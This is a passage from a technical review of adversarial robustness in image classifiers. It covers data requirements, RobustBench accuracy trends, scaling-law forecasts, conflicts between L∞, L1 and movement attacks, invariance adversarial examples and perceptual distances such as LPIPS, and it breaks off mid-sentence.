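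But most of each weight is noise. The weights average about 4 in size, whereas the true centre would give weights of size 1. If an attacker may change each input by 0.25, the score can move by $0.25 \times 10{,}000 \times 4.07 \approx 10{,}200$, which cancels the typical margin and reduces accuracy to roughly a half. If the developer averages 25 examples instead, the standard deviation of the noise in the weights falls to 1. The attacker can then move the score by only about 2,900, and almost no attack succeeds.

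Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with the noise scaled so that one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness at larger budgets $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For a fixed budget, the need for data grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, so cleverer training can't get around it.

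The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every input value is exactly +1 or −1, the model can round each value before classifying, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a few examples are again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step gave almost the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training. Rounding doesn't work this way for colour photographs, because their pixels take many intermediate values.

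Schmidt and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. Much of the robustness it learned in training did not carry over to new images.

### What better training has gained

Yang and colleagues found the same shortfall in several robust training methods. One of them, TRADES, has a setting $\beta$ that controls how heavily training penalises changes in the output when an attacker alters the input. On Restricted ImageNet, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 79.90% to 82.13% but lowered standard accuracy from 92.27% to 88.92%.

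Changing the training method can improve both standard and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on details of the training set. On SVHN, with $\beta = 3$, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, with $\beta = 6$, standard accuracy rose by 0.23 points and robust accuracy by 3.74 points. These results come from a ten-step PGD attack, so the true robust accuracy may be somewhat lower. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised standard accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

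Results over a longer period show the same pattern. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy measured for each. The table lists the best CIFAR-10 entries by year of publication, for an L∞ budget of 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
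| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Standard and robust accuracy both rise throughout the table, so the 2018 model's low standard accuracy was not a necessary result of its robustness. Much of the apparent trade-off in 2018 therefore came from a shortage of data or a weakness in training. The table can't separate these causes well because later developers used larger networks and more data as well as better methods. The leading 2024 model trained on some 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in the original training set.

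The leaderboard's top model has standard accuracy about six points below the best on CIFAR-10, which is now close to 100%. The gap is only about one point when the comparison is with a much smaller ordinary network on the same leaderboard, which has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Some developers recover part of the lost accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. The best such combination has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy.

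Progress on this benchmark has slowed. The April list has no entries from 2025 or 2026, and the 2024 model was still first in May 2026 in the model list of *RobustBench*, the software package by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues behind the leaderboard. The gap between standard and robust accuracy is much wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The leading model there had 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026.

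*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% against L∞ attacks on the full ImageNet collection, a record at the time. The model had a billion parameters and trained on a billion images. Attack budgets differ between collections, so similar scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 don't mean that the two are about equally difficult. RobustBench, for example, uses 4/255 on ImageNet, half its CIFAR-10 budget.

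### Would more scale close the gap?

The 2024 leader on CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know how far larger models and more data could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of these reduces to

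$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the test loss, which mixes performance with and without attacks. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited number of parameters and training images.

The formulas showed that the previous record holder used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size scored about one point higher under attack.

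Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation developers use, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best model took a little over $10^{21}$. The forecast is uncertain because it extrapolates almost a billion times beyond the largest experiment and assumes today's kind of network and training. At most, it shows that scaling up current methods cannot realistically close the gap.

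To test whether the limit near 90% comes from a flaw in the formula or in the task, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Assuming the three people would have correctly classified every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. Their accuracy on the 2,629 images was 25% lower with the attack than without it, so blurry originals can't be the main reason for their mistakes.

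Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, often because the image now clearly showed another kind of object. The others were too ambiguous to recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

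This complicates the argument from separation. The 8/255 budget is far too small to turn one CIFAR-10 photograph into another with a different label, but it is apparently large enough to change the label people would give some images. A classifier that always kept the original label would score 100% on the benchmark but disagree with people about those altered images. Robustness as the benchmark defines it therefore conflicts with human judgement there, much as it conflicts with the most probable label in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

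The human estimate is rough because it comes from only three colleagues. The comparison also favors humans, because the attack targeted the network. An attacker who could search for changes that confuse people would lower the human figure. The count of invalid images may be too low, because the participants looked only at images that had fooled one particular model.

Even on the valid images, the model is about 17 points behind the human estimate, so faulty test images account for only part of the gap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines what else still separates robust networks from people. Its experiments cover 18 networks, most of them from RobustBench. For each class, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to the class. They did this many times and estimated in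 how many directions the resulting images varied:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the answer was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The figure fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the images that even these networks accepted looked like noise, although a few from the classes with the lowest figures were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

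The estimate for humans is probably too low, since people would recognize a horse in many pictures that look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. The link with robustness is also only a correlation, because none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the number of directions. Still, a network that confidently classifies noise as a horse has much left to learn about what horses look like, and these results don't suggest that learning this would make it less accurate on ordinary photographs.

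## Why does protection against one kind of change fail against another?

Adversarial training makes a model rely on patterns that survive one set of perturbations, but a different set may destroy those patterns. A network trained against slight changes to every pixel can still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot or rotates the image. On some simple data, no classifier can resist two such attacks at once. The conflict has been milder on photographs so far, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the images and how much from the training methods.

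### The attacker's distance and the data's distance

The Gaussian problem of Ilyas and colleagues is the easiest place to see why the choice of set matters. Inputs labelled +1 form a bell-shaped cloud around a mean $\mu$, and inputs labelled −1 form a cloud of the same shape around $-\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely the clouds spread in each direction. A model that learns $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ has its own measure of how far an input lies from the centre of its class, the squared Mahalanobis distance:

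$$(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

This distance measures steps in standard deviations of the data, so a step of length 1 counts as larger in directions where the data vary less. Under an L2 limit, an attacker can move equally far in every direction, however much the data vary along it.

In the first theorem, the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a price of $C$ times the squared length of the change. (The printed theorem omits the square, but the proof uses it.) The attacker pushes each input away from the centre of its class for as long as the gain is worth the price. On average, the squared Mahalanobis distance then rises by

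$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. Ilyas and colleagues treat this rise as the loss that the attack adds. If the values vary independently, with variances $v_i$, the formula becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

and each fraction is the factor by which the attacker stretches an input's distance from the class mean in that direction. $C$ has to be large enough to keep every denominator positive, because otherwise the attacker would gain by going on forever.

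With two input values and $C = 4$, if both variances are 1, both factors are 4/3 and the added loss is about 1.56. If the variances are 1.5 and 0.5, the total is the same, but the factors are 1.2 and 2 and the added loss is 3.44. Most of that loss comes from the second value, which varies less. A small movement in that direction has a large effect in the model, but it counts the same toward the attacker's limit as an equal movement in any other direction. That direction is the non-robust feature in this problem. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the added loss is always lowest when the variances are equal.

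The uneven spread of the data is only part of the cause, because the added loss also depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. Suppose they are measured relative to the spread of the data, so that a change of one standard deviation counts the same in both directions. Dividing each input value by its standard deviation turns the uneven cloud into a round one with variances of 1, and turns the new measure into ordinary squared length. The added loss falls from 3.44 to 1.56, even though the data and the model are the same as before. This last step extends the theorem of Ilyas and colleagues by a change of coordinates and does not appear in their work.

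The added loss measures how unlikely an attacked input is under the model, not how often the model mislabels such inputs. The theorem therefore explains where fragile directions come from but does not predict an error rate.

The second theorem describes what happens when the developer trains against an L2 attacker. The model still learns the correct means, but it replaces each true variance $v$ with a larger one:

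$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

The term $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget. (The result holds for small budgets, and for a slightly relaxed problem in which the attacker has to respect the budget on average instead of on every input.) With $1/\lambda = 0.5$, the true variances of 1.5 and 0.5 become about 2.40 and 1.31, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.8. If the class means are equally far apart in both directions, an ordinary classifier gives the low-variance value three times the weight of the other, compared with about 1.8 times for the robust classifier.

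Robust training has thus blended the distance implied by the data with the attacker's L2 distance. Ilyas and colleagues compare this to giving the model a prior, an assumption built in before it sees any data, about which features to rely on. But this prior is based on an attacker who measures changes by L2 distance. For an attacker who uses another measure, changes in different directions count as small, and L2 training gives no particular reason to expect the model to be insensitive to them.

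### Two attackers that no classifier can resist

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that adding more attackers to a model's training sometimes cannot protect it against all of them. They call two kinds of change mutually exclusive if every possible model's error rates against the two attackers average at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of labels. With two labels, that means no model does better on average than one that ignores its input.

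Their example is the task that Tsipras and colleagues had used to set accuracy against robustness, with one strong feature and many weak ones, each with an average of $\eta$ in the label's direction. Let $R(f;S)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ against an attacker limited to the set $S$. Let $S_\infty$ contain all changes of L∞ size up to $2\eta$, and $S_1$ all changes of L1 size up to 2. Then for every classifier $f$,

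$$\frac{R(f;S_\infty) + R(f;S_1)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}$$

The earlier numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose there is one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. The L∞ attacker may change every feature by 0.06, which reverses the weak features but not the strong one. The L1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 to move the strong feature from 1 to −1. Shifting all the weak features by 0.06 would take an L1 budget of 600, so this attacker cannot shift them all.

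Inputs labelled +1 after the L∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs labelled −1 after the L1 attack. In both, the strong feature looks like that of a +1 and the weak features look like those of a −1, so a classifier can't tell them apart. If it answers +1 on 70% of them, it is right on 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the accuracies against these two attacks add up to 100%. Attackers who choose their changes better can only lower this sum.

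| What the classifier uses | Accuracy under the L∞ attack | Accuracy under the L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.86% |
| Nothing (always answers +1) | 50% | 50% |

Linear classifiers have a related tradeoff. If the weight vector's Euclidean length is fixed, an L∞ attacker does the least damage when only a few weights are nonzero, and an L1 attacker when all the weights are equal in size.

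### Moving the picture

*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a 2017 paper by Logan Engstrom, Brandon Tran and colleagues, described an attack that only rotates and shifts the picture. Tramèr and Boneh ran it on standard networks, trying every combination of small movements, with shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Accuracy fell from 95.7% to 5.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to zero on MNIST. Shifting a digit 3 pixels to the left barely matters to a person, but it turns many black pixels white and many white ones black, so the shifted image lies well outside a small L∞ ball around the original. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues had found that making a network more robust to L∞ changes sometimes made it less robust to these movements.

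Tramèr and Boneh proved that a similar conflict is unavoidable in a version of their task where the features lie on a grid. One attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions by swapping it with a weak one. A classifier that ignores all $N$ positions resists this attacker, but it has only weak features left, which an L∞ attacker can reverse. A classifier that reads the strong feature in its usual place resists the L∞ attacker, but the first attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. Any classifier's average error against the two attackers is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

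Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 49$. For one set of parameters, Tramèr and Boneh found a classifier with less than 10% error against the L∞ attacker, and another with less than 10% error against the shifts. They estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

### Results on digits and photographs

To see how much of this carries over to images, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against one attacker or several. Their joint training puts a second maximum inside the usual formula:

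$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training image, the developer runs an attack from every set $\Delta_i$ and trains on the one that does the most harm. Training on all the attacks at once gave similar results. The standard L1 version of PGD is too slow for training because it changes only one input value at each step, so the method uses a new L1 attack that changes a larger group of promising values together.

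The table shows their results on 1,000 MNIST test images. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all three attackers.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
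| All three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training against L∞ gave no protection against L1, since 12.1% is no better than the undefended network's 12.4%. L1 and L2 are more alike, and training against either one helped a good deal against the other.

On CIFAR-10, training against L1 changes protected against L∞ changes much better than training against L∞ protected against L1. Training against L1 changes of up to 2000/255 gave 66.2% accuracy against those changes and 53.4% against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Training against L∞ gave 71.0% accuracy against L∞ but only 16.4% against L1. The two limits allow very different changes to an image. The L1 attacker can move about eight of the 3,072 values across their full range, whereas the L∞ attacker can change every value slightly, for a total L1 size of 48, about six times the L1 limit.

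If the sets did not conflict, a single network could at best match the specialist for the harder attack. The next table compares that upper limit with the results of joint training.

| Images | Attackers | Best specialist, any attack | Joint training, any attack | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, L1 and L2 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| MNIST | L∞ and movement | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
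| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and movement | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Joint training is worthwhile, because a network trained only against L∞ changes has almost no defence against movement. But it falls short of the ceiling every time, usually by 5 to 8 points. The gap is 19 points on MNIST in the first row, though much of that may come from a weakness in the training method.

The first layer of the L∞-trained MNIST network contained filters that respond only to pixel values above about 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, with a value of 0, so an L∞ attacker who may add at most 0.3 can't activate these filters. The filters work much like the rounding step of Schmidt and colleagues, and they protect well against that attacker. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels past the threshold. But until a pixel reaches it, the filter's output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and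 PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise. Researchers call this gradient masking. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked the network with PGD under an L2 limit, its accuracy appeared to be 78.1%. An attack that ignores gradients and uses only the model's predictions reduced this to 14.0%.

The network trained against all three attackers learned similar filters. During training, the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks on it were weaker than they should have been, so it learned less from them than it could have. The 52.4% is therefore poor evidence of how much the three sets conflict on handwritten digits.

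### Does the conflict have to exist on real images?

The theorems show that some perturbation sets conflict on some data, but not that every pair of sets conflicts or that any pair must conflict on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suspect that current models learn superficial patterns with similar properties.

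Even in the constructed task, the conflict depends on the budgets. In another version, there are 10,000 weak features with an average of 0.02, and the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time. The L∞ budget is 1.5 times $\eta$ instead of twice, and the L1 budget is 3. Tramèr and Boneh give a classifier that is at least 65% accurate against both attackers together:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + 0.02\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} x_i\Big)$$

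where $x_0$ is the strong feature. For an input labelled +1, the strong feature normally contributes 3 to the score and the weak ones contribute 4 on average. The L∞ attacker can take 6 away from the weak features' contribution. The L1 attacker can turn the 3 into −3, but because the classifier looks only at the sign of $x_0$, pushing it further achieves nothing, and the rest of the budget hardly affects the weak features. Either way, the average score stays at about 1, on the correct side of zero. Slightly tighter limits on one attacker have turned an impossible problem into one that a fairly simple rule can partly solve.

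The image experiments also suggest that training is part of the problem. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks fit both attacks with 100% accuracy on their training images and fell short only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may be memorizing more because they can't find features that survive both attacks. That is possible, but too little training data would produce the same results. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* had already shown that a model can need more data when it faces even one attacker. In small experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 10,000 training images, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports lower robust accuracy against attackers who could use L1, L2 or L∞ changes, but adding training images still reduced the error.

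The second detail concerns movement attacks. When an attacker shifts or turns a CIFAR-10 picture, black pixels fill the gap at the edge. A simple combined system could check for these pixels, use the movement specialist if it finds them and use the L∞ specialist otherwise. By Tramèr and Boneh's reckoning, it would have the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks. Their networks trained on both attacks at once did not reach that average, although the clue was in every moved picture. They take this as a possible sign of some limitation in adversarial training. (Spotting black edges is not much of a defence in practice, of course, since a real attacker could fill the gap with something else.)

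### Training against several norms since 2019

Later work has improved joint training, though mostly by a few points at a time. In 2020 Maini and colleagues introduced multi-steepest descent (MSD), which computes a candidate change for each norm during the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The developer then trains against a single attack that can draw on all the norms.

MSD still has to fit every kind of robustness into one set of parameters. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) try to avoid this. They train one network against L1 and another against L∞, hold both fixed, and look for a curved path between their parameters along which every network still works reasonably well. Resistance to L1 peaks near one end of the path, resistance to L∞ near the other, and resistance to L2 in between. They turn a few of these networks into specialists that share most of their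 layers, and add a small router that chooses a specialist for each input.

The attacker can also target the router. A change that sends an L1-attacked image to a specialist with no resistance to L1 defeats the system, however good the other specialists are. Zhang and Wang therefore leave out networks that are too weak against any one norm, even if they are excellent against another.

Their system was more accurate than MSD against all three norms together on both datasets they tested. It outperformed the strongest competing method by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

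Developers of leading robust models often still train and test them against one norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench were much less accurate against the worst of several kinds of change than on average across all of them. This evidence comes from a single independent researcher and is weak on its own, but it agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's earlier measurements.

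A longer list of norms also leaves out attackers who mix them. Tramèr and Boneh gave an attacker part of one budget and the remaining share of the other, for instance a small rotation followed by fainter pixel changes than usual. Mixing two Lp attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier, because the effect on the score is a weighted average of the effects of the two pure attacks, and one of those is always at least as strong. But mixing defeats the classifier that partly solved the constructed task. The attacker uses two-thirds of the L∞ budget to shift the weak features until their average is zero, and the remaining third of the L1 budget is enough to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can beat guessing.

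On real images, mixing two kinds of change lowered accuracy most when one of them was movement. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker mixed L∞ and L1 changes, and from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker mixed L∞ changes with movement. On MNIST, mixing L∞ changes with movement cut accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%, even though the network had trained against both and the two together never exceeded one full budget.

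## Could a better measure of similarity become the standard?

A better measure of similarity can make a robustness test cover more kinds of change, but the ideal measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Any list of norms and movements will leave out some harmless-looking change. A developer could instead let the attacker make any change that leaves the right answer the same, but checking whether a change does so requires the same judgement the model is learning to make.

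### Why the ideal set is out of reach

Suppose a developer has a program that can tell whether any two images have the same correct label, as judged by careful people. The developer could take one labelled picture from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, compare a new photograph with all ten, and use the label of the one that matches. This method would never fail, so the developer would already have the perfect classifier they are trying to train.

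*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for distances. It calls a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same right answer than to any image with a different one. With an aligned distance, the nearest of the ten labelled pictures always has the right label. Conversely, a developer with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't.

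Alignment is a strong requirement, since every cat must be closer to every other cat than to any dog. The proof doesn't rule out a more conservative standard, such as a ball so small that no change inside it alters the right answer, but such a ball leaves out many harmless changes.

People can judge similarity themselves, but far too slowly for training. In one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ten-step PGD produces half a million altered images.

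### Norms fail in both directions

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One change to it, with an L2 length of 24.3, is nearly invisible. Another, with a length of only 23.2, removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. (They concede that the example is ambiguous, because there are two objects in the picture.)

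With an L2 limit of 23, a model can pass the test and still fail on an image that looks the same as the original. With a limit of 24.3, a model can pass only if it goes on answering "tennis ball" after the ball has gone. The same dilemma arises for any distance that isn't aligned. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different right answer:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ belongs to another class}\}$$

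The test can leave out larger harmless changes if the limit is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, and it rewards the wrong answer on some images if the limit is above it.

L2 limits cause this problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size made no visible difference. L∞ limits have the same problem. In 2018, Co and colleagues showed that changes of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Sharif and colleagues reported that year that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

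### When the right answer changes and the model's does not

If the limit is too generous, an attacker can alter what a picture shows while the model keeps its old answer. Jacobsen and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance adversarial example. For a model $f$, an original image $x$ and an altered image $x^*$, the conditions are

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \ne \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$$

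The extreme case is a model that answers "3" to every digit. No change to the image can alter its answer, but it is wrong about every other digit. The rounding step that protects MNIST models has a milder form of this weakness. Grey strokes with values just under 0.5 can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, but rounding erases them, so the model receives the same image it would have received without them.

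Both teams searched for such changes on MNIST. For each test digit, they took training digits with other labels, rotated, shifted and resized them slightly, and picked the closest match. Then, without using any model, they made the test digit as similar to the match as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

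| How the researchers altered the digits | Digits that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| By program, changing about 26 of 784 pixels (L0) | 55% |
| By program, L∞ limit 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L∞ limit 0.3 | 26% |
| By program, L∞ limit 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L∞ limit 0.4 | 88% |

The first two figures depend on which digits count as changed. The 2019 paper also gives 48% and 14%, which count only digits to which at least 70% of people gave the same new label. The higher figures probably count every digit whose most common label changed. Under either count, the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 is large enough to change what some digits are.

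One network comes with a proof that it gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits after any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by program at that limit, it gave the original label to 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, and the changes made that label wrong for many of these digits.

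Making a network more robust to changes that preserve the right answer can therefore make it worse at recognizing changes that alter the answer. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same kind of network against L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people on digits whose right answer had changed. This harm also extended to changes larger than those the training protected against. A network trained at 0.3 was 92% accurate against PGD at that limit but 7% accurate at 0.4, so its protection ended roughly at its training limit. But a network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on the digits altered by 0.3 or more.

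Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. At the 0.3 limit, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33% of the digits that had changed label, while a network trained against L∞ agreed on none. But only 21 digits had changed label, and the undefended network in the 2019 paper also got every one of them wrong.

A network can learn to ignore such large changes and still score well on ordinary digits because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, which leaves few in-between cases to expose the problem. Tramèr and colleagues argue that MNIST also contains overly robust features, which predict the label and survive very large changes but do not determine what the digit is. One is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify 8s in MNIST but is presumably little help in identifying handwritten 8s in general.

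They illustrate the idea with a constructed task. One input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is by definition the right answer. Another is +1 or −1 and, for one choice of settings, matches that sign in 99% of the collected data. A classifier that reads only the second input still gives the original label about 99% of the time under L∞ changes of up to 0.99. But a change of more than 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first input, which changes the right answer. A benchmark that allows changes of up to 0.99 and scores against the original labels would therefore rank this classifier above one that is always right.

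When Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large L∞ changes still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did. They used MNIST because researchers could not yet make models robust to such large changes on photographs. Their experiments therefore don't measure how common the problem is at the smaller limits used for photographs, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found that a limit of 8/255 is large enough to change the label people give some CIFAR-10 images.

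### Distances taken from a neural network

Norm balls are still common despite these problems. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) uses a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ as its example of "close", and RobustBench was still ranking CIFAR-10 models using an L∞ limit in April 2026. Several groups have looked for a broader measure of similarity that doesn't require a perfect labeller.

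Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ask whether a person can see any difference between two images, which is easier to judge than whether the right answer has changed. Someone can tell that two pictures of an unfamiliar bird look alike without knowing what the bird is. But the resulting set of allowed changes leaves out visible attacks, such as a conspicuous patch pasted onto a photograph.

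They measure visible difference with LPIPS, a distance that other researchers had proposed for comparing images. A developer runs both images through an image network, records the activity in its layers, and rescales it so that large layers do not dominate. If $\phi(x)$ is the resulting list of numbers, the distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

To test whether LPIPS distance matches what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven kinds of attack at three sizes each. When they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image network, the average distance for an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference ($r = 0.94$). Two of the seven attacks search for adversarial images at a small LPIPS distance, which made them a hard test of the measure.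 Still, a correlation between averages doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for any single image.

The classification skill of the network behind LPIPS can't fully explain its success, because even distances from an untrained network matched people's judgements better than L2 did. That skill could still explain part of it, and to that extent LPIPS would indirectly bring back the need for a perfect labeller.

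Laidlaw and colleagues then used the distance for adversarial training, allowing any perturbation that kept the image within an LPIPS limit of the original. They tested the networks on ImageNet-100 against five attacks that the perceptual training had not used: L∞, L2, warping, recolouring, and changes to the image's compressed JPEG form. The last column of the table shows results for their own strongest attack within an LPIPS limit.

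| Training | No attack | Any of the five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best accuracy against the five attacks together, which is good evidence that one well-chosen set can replace several narrower ones. But no network came close to passing the perceptual test itself. On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy against the strongest LPIPS attack was 9.8%, from a network whose accuracy on unaltered images had dropped to 71.6%.

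*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used LPIPS to compare attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist both noise and warping kept 36.1% accuracy under L∞ noise of up to 8/255. When the attack could also move each pixel by up to 0.4 pixels, accuracy fell to 22.8%, and the average LPIPS distance fell too, from 2.83 to 2.63 (multiplied by 1,000). The stronger attack's images were also closer to the originals by SSIM, an older similarity measure. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore has good reason to leave the L∞ ball. No people judged these images, however, so this conclusion depends on both measures being right.

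To make a perceptual distance the standard, researchers would also have to agree on which network computes it, since different networks give different distances, and on the distance at which a change becomes visible. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this threshold may vary from image to image.

### Scores over attacks kept out of training

Another proposal leaves similarity undefined and tests a model on attacks that its developer did not train against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, chose six: L1 changes, warping, JPEG changes, and artificial fog, snow and patterned noise. The attacker optimizes the fog and snow, for example by adjusting the direction of the snowflakes. For each attack $A$, the score of a model $M$ is

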